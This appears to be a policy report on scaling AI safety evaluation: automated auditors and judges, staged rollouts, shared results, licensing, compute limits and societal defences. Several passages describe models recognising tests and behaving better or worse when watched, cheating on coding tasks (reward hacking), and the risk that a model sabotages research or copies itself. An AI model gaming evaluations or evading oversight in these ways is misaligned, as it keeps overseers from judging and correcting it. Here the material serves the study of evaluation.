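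The method suits the settings around an AI model. A developer might let users switch ten features on or off, including web search, file uploads and memory. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's prices, with eight repeats, testing a model in six configurations would cost about $214,000, while testing all 1,024 would cost $36 million. The six don't include the configuration with every tool on and every safeguard off, which is probably the most dangerous, so an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should add it as a seventh.

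Combinatorial testing is much less suited to the text that users type. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their conclusions to software whose settings have few possible values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. A conversation with a model is a sequence of messages, and each message could have almost any wording.

There is also less reason to expect an AI model's failures to have simple causes. In slides on the NIST research, Kuhn (2016) compared the faults with 7,685 "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. The number of conditions in a statement followed much the same pattern as the number behind a fault. This suggests that software faults involve few conditions because programmers rarely write statements with many. Nobody writes the conditions inside a neural network, so a jailbreak might depend on a dozen features of a prompt. Attackers also search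 for rare combinations, so tests that find 90% of ordinary faults may offer little protection against them.

### Staged rollout and rollback

Some faults appear only when real people use the software. In a *staged rollout*, a company first gives a new version to perhaps 1% of its users and compares crashes and complaints with those for the old version. If nothing goes wrong, it extends the release in steps; otherwise, it restores the old version, which is called a *rollback*. Suppose a service has 100 million users and a fault harms one in 10,000 of them. Releasing the new version to everyone would harm 10,000 people, but only about 100 would be harmed if the company noticed the fault during the 1% stage.

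Google automates a similar step inside the company. When its system identifies the change that broke a test, it can undo that change without waiting for a person. Kondareddy and colleagues report that this takes between half an hour and several hours from the first failure. When engineers checked more than 250 of the system's search results by hand, five had identified the wrong change. To avoid undoing harmless changes, the system usually acts only when the same change appears to have broken at least ten tests. An AI company could set a similar rule, such as restoring the old model if several separate safeguard measures get worse at once.

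Staged rollout works for models that a company runs on its own servers, but it catches only the problems the company measures. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, and it went ahead with the release partly because those users seemed to like it.

A small first stage is also unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If 50 of the 100 million users were capable of planning a biological attack, a random 1% of users would have only a 39% chance of including at least one of them. For dangerous abilities, choosing the early users makes more sense than selecting them at random. A company could start with security researchers who try to break the safeguards, then add customers whose identity it has checked, and open the model to everyone last.

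Even when a model runs only on a company's own servers, rollback can't take back instructions a user has already read or undo what an AI agent has done to someone else's computer. Rollback doesn't work at all once the model's weights are public.

### Recognising malware families

Antivirus companies handle far more new files than any AI evaluator handles models. Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before (Kaspersky, *The number of the year*, 2025). In 2026 it is detecting 522,000 a day (CNews, *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов*, 2026), about 200 times the number of models that people add to Hugging Face each day. If each file took an analyst an hour, Kaspersky would need about 65,000 analysts working eight hours a day to check them all by hand.

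Early antivirus programs compared each file with a list of *signatures*, patterns of data found in known malware. Someone had to examine a malicious file before writing its signature, and criminals learned to alter their files automatically so that the signatures no longer matched. The security company WatchGuard reported in July 2025 that the number of distinct malware samples it detected had risen by 171% in a quarter, along with a significant increase in malware that signatures miss. WatchGuard sells protection against such malware, so it has an interest in stressing the trend.

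Antivirus companies therefore also group malware into *families* of programs that share code, usually because criminals reuse and adapt earlier work. A rule that matches the shared code can catch thousands of files that no analyst has seen. Antivirus programs also monitor what software does. A program that suddenly encrypts all of a user's documents is probably ransomware, whichever family it belongs to. To study a suspicious file safely, analysts can run it in an isolated environment. Some malware checks for such an environment and stays inactive if it finds one, much as an AI model might behave better when it detects a test.

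Ancestry tests could let hosting platforms recognise families of AI models in the same way. If a platform removed a dangerous model, it could search new uploads for slightly altered copies and block them without fully evaluating each one. But belonging to a family is much weaker evidence of danger for models than for malware, because every member of a malware family is malicious, while most of Qwen's derivatives are probably harmless. Family recognition is therefore most useful for finding descendants of a variant that evaluators already know is dangerous. It would miss distilled models, just as a rule based on shared code misses malware rewritten from scratch.

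Antivirus software watches how programs behave, but this method is harder to apply to AI models. Possible victims want antivirus software on their computers, whereas someone who misuses a downloaded model has no reason to install a monitor. Only companies that host models can watch for suspicious use, such as an account that probes thousands of websites for security flaws.

Possible victims can also monitor their own systems. A bank that stops an intruder from copying its customer database is protected whether a person or a model planned the attack, and whether or not anyone had tested the model. Such monitoring reduces the hacking risk from untested models, but it does little against biological weapons. The nearest equivalent there is for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

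## Raising testing capacity or slowing releases

A testing backlog shrinks only if evaluators finish more evaluations or fewer models need them. Software companies raised their testing capacity by automating nearly all their tests. Evaluators of AI models can't automate as fully, because people still design scenarios, probe the model and read what it did, but AI models can now do part of that work.

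### AI models as evaluators

To use Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an AI agent that manages a company's email and comes across evidence of fraud. An *auditor* model then writes the user's messages to the *target*, the model under test, and invents tools and their outputs. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A *judge* model scores the conversation for traits such as deception or flattery. According to Anthropic, testing an idea this way takes only minutes of a researcher's time.

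Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes tests in which each target went through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, and three judges scored all 362 conversations. A person who spent 15 minutes reading each conversation would need about 90 hours to read them all, but less than five hours to read only the 5% with the most worrying scores.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. One model works out what the behaviour involves, writes scenarios that might provoke it and acts them out with the model being tested. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to create tests for four behaviours and run them on 16 models.

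Gupta and colleagues checked the judge models by scoring 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. With so few conversations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. They had also refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Opus 4.1's mistakes. In another test, they gave target models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the normal one in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself about as much.

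Judges are less reliable on matters of opinion. In *ATOD* (2026), a test of AI assistants, a human reviewer agreed with 94% of a judge's decisions overall, but only 82% of its decisions about whether an assistant's unprompted suggestions were helpful. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the length and order of answers can also sway a judge.

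The auditor's instructions can affect the result even more. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats to complete a task. With one pair of auditor and target, giving the auditor a real codebase to imitate cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. With another pair, giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of that test, without the records, had much of the same effect. A regulator comparing models would therefore have to fix the auditor's model and instructions in advance.

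Slater and colleagues also had trouble with the safeguards on the models they used for testing. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to grade so many conversations that they replaced it, and OpenAI's systems blocked some audits by GPT-5.6 Sol as possible cybersecurity risks. Evaluators may need special versions of these models to test for the most dangerous behaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

Automated tests are much less useful if a model can tell them from real use and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test and real conversations and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a random test conversation was rated as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were better at this than their predecessors. Chow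 (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had shown almost no sign of recognising tests but came close to American ones within a few months.

Recognising a test also seems to affect models' behaviour more often than before. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, it found that this recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

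In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a coding task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

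Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and misstating the test's purpose made them worse. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model is a little more dangerous than its test results suggest.

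How often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it recognises one. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six open-weight models it examined, so a model can register the difference without mentioning it.

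Evaluators have tried to make tests more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a program that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and its developers also revised the scenarios. These changes cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. But some target models missed the opportunities to misbehave because the more realistic scenarios hid them among routine material.

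In a later project, Anthropic researchers supplied the auditor with system prompts, tools and code from real products. When a judge compared audits with real conversations, it found the audit more realistic 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. That is still below the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart. The measure is also shaky, because Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness* that judges tend to prefer whichever conversation they see second.

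Better wording has a limited effect because a model can often recognize a test from the harmful scenario itself, according to *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*. For example, an ordinary user rarely leaves an AI agent alone with evidence of fraud and a way to report it. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* adds that a convincing audit often needs a person to write a detailed description of the setting, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

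OpenAI avoids most of these clues by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then counted the bad replies. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as it did in real use. Across several releases, there were 13 cases in which the frequency of a particular kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

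The method can still be badly wrong. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one type of cheating 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. It is also unlikely to find a one-in-a-million request for help with a weapon. New developers have no past conversations to use, but Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful predictions from a public collection of chats, so the method is a realistic option for small developers and outside evaluators.

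### Shared blind spots

If the auditor, judge and target models come from the same company, they may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of harmful conversations. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, so the second judge helps much less.

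Evidence of such favouritism is mixed. Li and colleagues found that models judged conversations from their own family almost exactly as they judged those from other families. But the models were asked to tell tests from real use, and a judge might still miss a harmful assumption that it shares with the target. Petri 2.0 reduced this risk by using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Using judges from different companies may help less if training becomes cheap, because many new developers would probably train on the outputs of the same few leading models. Their models could then miss the same problems despite having different names and weights. Evaluators should therefore keep checking a random sample of the conversations that every judge passes, as well as the ones with worrying scores.

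### Stop repeating the same tests

Evaluators could also save money by sharing results. Hugging Face says a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run much the same tests on the same model. If a full set of automated agent tests with repeats costs $35,600, the four would spend $142,400 in total, and three-quarters of that would buy little new information.

Testing teams often can't reuse each other's work because a published score leaves out the prompt, the scaffold and the model's answers to individual questions. *Every Eval Ever*, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a standard format for these details and tools that convert results from popular testing programs to it. With the full records, a second team could look for cheating or try new variations instead of starting again.

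Sharing test results does not help with a new model that nobody has tested, and a developer could train on published questions and answers. Teams should repeat some tests independently, since sharing a result also spreads any mistake in it. For dangerous abilities, evaluators could share full records with each other and publish only a summary.

Shared tools help more developers. Anthropic has handed the testing tool Petri over to Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* is free and includes more than 170 scenarios. A new developer can use it from the first day instead of spending months building its own tests.

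### Who pays for more evaluators

Automation speeds up only the work that it can take over. If models do a share *a* of an evaluation and are *k* times as fast as people, capacity rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

If models do 70% of the work ten times as fast, evaluators can complete 2.7 times as many evaluations. Even if that 70% took no time, they could complete only 3.3 times as many. A tenfold increase would require automating more than 90% of the work. Automated tools such as Petri and Bloom test behaviour but don't replace biologists or uplift studies, so evaluators will also need more people.

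If the European Commission's 36-person unit can check 78 models a year, as assumed earlier, checking the 980 models in the example of cheap training would take about 450 people. The US centre's $10 million a year would pay for automated agent tests on about 280 models, with nothing left for staff.

Taylor (2026), who helped set up the federal testing effort in 2023, says in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that its team needed to work inside and alongside the leading companies but had neither the money nor the access. He wants Congress to fund such teams and federal agencies to require public test results for the AI systems they buy. Purchasing rules would affect companies that want government customers, but not someone who publishes model weights for free.

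Developers could pay instead, as generic drug makers do. A fee of 1% of training costs would raise $5 million from a $500 million run, half the US centre's annual budget. But if the same run cost $5.6 million three years later, the fee would raise only $56,000, and there would be more models to test. A flat fee would avoid that drop but fall hardest on small developers. A levy on the largest companies' total spending seems better. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and a 1% levy on that alone would have raised about $50 million.

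How the money reaches evaluators also matters. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading companies, which would test models that they volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) suggests a partial answer, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund without choosing who tests them, although having only a few specialised evaluators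 would limit random assignment.

### Testing during training

More evaluators won't prevent harm that happens before testing starts. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three such risks: someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist, employees could misuse a model that the public doesn't know about, or the model could sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before they let staff use a model widely, and to forecast those abilities before training. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research makes a similar case, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports it.

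Tests run early in training may also be harder for a model to recognise. Li and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 20% of the time at one stage of its training and 80% at a later stage. An early result doesn't guarantee how the final model will behave, since further training can also change its behaviour. But if behaviour suddenly improved just as test recognition rose, that would be a useful warning that the model may be behaving better because it recognises the tests.

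Testing every saved copy of a model would be far too much work. The developers of Pythia, a family of 16 small research models, published 154 copies of each, or 2,464 in all. Perlitz and colleagues noted that testing so many could cost more than training the models.

A developer could instead save its experts for the important stages. It could put 1,000 short questions to each of 20 copies for $200 in total and run the agent tests on four of them for about $17,600. Experts could then spend four weeks on the model before wide internal use and another week before release checking what had changed. The expert work would take five weeks, compared with four for one full evaluation and 12 for three.

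Testing models that companies never release would add more work. If a developer used three new models internally for each one it released, this schedule would take 13 weeks of expert work per release. Some of the extra work would be easier to fit in, because evaluators could start when they had time instead of waiting for a release date. But the developer would have to let outsiders see its unfinished models, which would increase the risk of leaks.

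### Release slots and licences

Spreading releases out is the mildest way to reduce the pressure on testers. If one team receives two models on the same day, four weeks before their planned release, it can give each only two weeks. If the second model and its release both come four weeks later, each gets the full four. Companies could arrange this voluntarily, or a regulator could make them book a testing slot before setting a release date.

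Slots don't add capacity, so the queue would still grow if models kept arriving faster than they could be tested. Large companies could also book slots far ahead and leave newcomers waiting, though a regulator could reserve some for new developers and limit how many each company holds. Users would still go without the benefits of every model in the queue, and a foreign developer could publish a similar model in the meantime.

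A licence could apply to each model or to the developer. Licensing developers means less work for regulators when each developer makes many versions, because inspectors check a company's staff, security and testing methods once and then audit a few models. It saves less work if cheap training brings in many new companies. Licensing developers would also favour established companies. If meeting the conditions cost $2 million, that would add 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million training run and 36% to the cost of a $5.6 million one. Simpler conditions for developers whose models are far below a danger threshold would reduce this burden.

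*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build and require safety guarantees before anyone builds the rest. This would prevent theft and internal misuse of the banned systems, which testing before release can't do. But developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so strict guarantee requirements could in effect ban the other systems too, while loose ones might add paperwork without improving safety.

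### Compute limits and coordinated pacing

A limit on the size of training runs is easier to enforce, because the largest runs need huge data centres. But a fixed limit only delays an ability. Suppose an ability takes ten times the permitted compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, the ability fits under the limit after log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years. If they cut it to a tenth each year, it takes one year.

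Under the earlier assumptions about chips and algorithms, the same training run would cost only about $22 million by the time it became legal. Companies the size of Z.ai and MiniMax could afford that, so the delay might let them reach the ability at about the same time as the leaders. Without the limit, one of the leaders would probably get there first, giving testers time to study its model. A limit therefore makes sense only if governments use the two years to expand testing, or keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. A much lower limit would be harder to enforce, since about 3,000 H100 chips could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in three months.

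The leading companies could also agree to slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI said the industry hadn't solved its safety problems well enough to keep growing at top speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). An agreement among a few companies would be quicker to arrange than a law, and it would cover the companies where new dangers probably appear first. However, rivals who agree to delay products may break competition law unless governments approve the agreement, and the companies could use it to protect their profits.

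How much time a slowdown provides also depends on the developers who don't take part. If only the leaders paused for a year, open-weight developers, who are about four months behind, would probably catch up well before the year ended. Most of the followers are Chinese, so a long pause would need an agreement between governments and a way to check that both sides kept to it. Developers could pause for a few weeks to finish a worrying evaluation without either.

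Even a successful pause helps only if testers use the time. If testing capacity grows by 50% a year, a one-year delay gives evaluators one and a half times the capacity, which would hardly matter if ten times as many models arrived. The delay would help much more if governments used the year to train evaluators and build secure facilities.

### Defences where testing can't reach

No release rule covers private copies of open-weight models, so society also needs protection from models that nobody has tested. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They recommend that society also reduce the damage a given ability can do once it has spread.

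In the July break-in, a defence worked after testing precautions had failed. According to Taylor, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack five days before OpenAI realised that it came from one of its own tests.

For hacking, the gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Developers can give software companies, banks and hospitals early access to a new model so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similarly capable model. Fixing a flaw protects against every model that could have exploited it. But many small organisations install updates slowly, and some industrial equipment is hard to update at all.

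Biological defences take longer to build. DNA suppliers can start screening orders fairly soon, but better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production take years and cost much more. They would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no AI-assisted attack came. Until these defences are in place, testing the most capable models for biological dangers remains especially important.

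### Which costs grow with the number of models

The measures differ most in what happens to their cost if the number of models rises tenfold.

| Measure | What its cost depends on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audits | Number of models, at a low cost for each | Models that recognise tests |
| Expert evaluation | Number of models near a threshold | Shortage of specialists |
| Shared results | Mostly fixed | Models nobody has tested |
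| Company audits and licences | Number of developers | Foreign and anonymous developers |
| Testing during training | Number of models trained, including unreleased ones | Developers who refuse access |
| Compute limits | Number of large data centres | Small, efficient training runs |
| Societal defences | Number of systems and people to protect | Slow to build, especially in biology |

Defences whose cost doesn't depend on the number of models become better value as that number grows. Suppose a programme to repair widely used software costs $500 million a year. The same money would buy automated agent tests for about 14,000 models. If only 100 models a year were capable of serious hacking, testing them all would cost about $3.6 million, which would clearly be good value. Testing 50,000 would cost $1.8 billion, and attackers could still use private copies that nobody had tested. The repairs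 would cost the same in either case and would also protect against the private copies.
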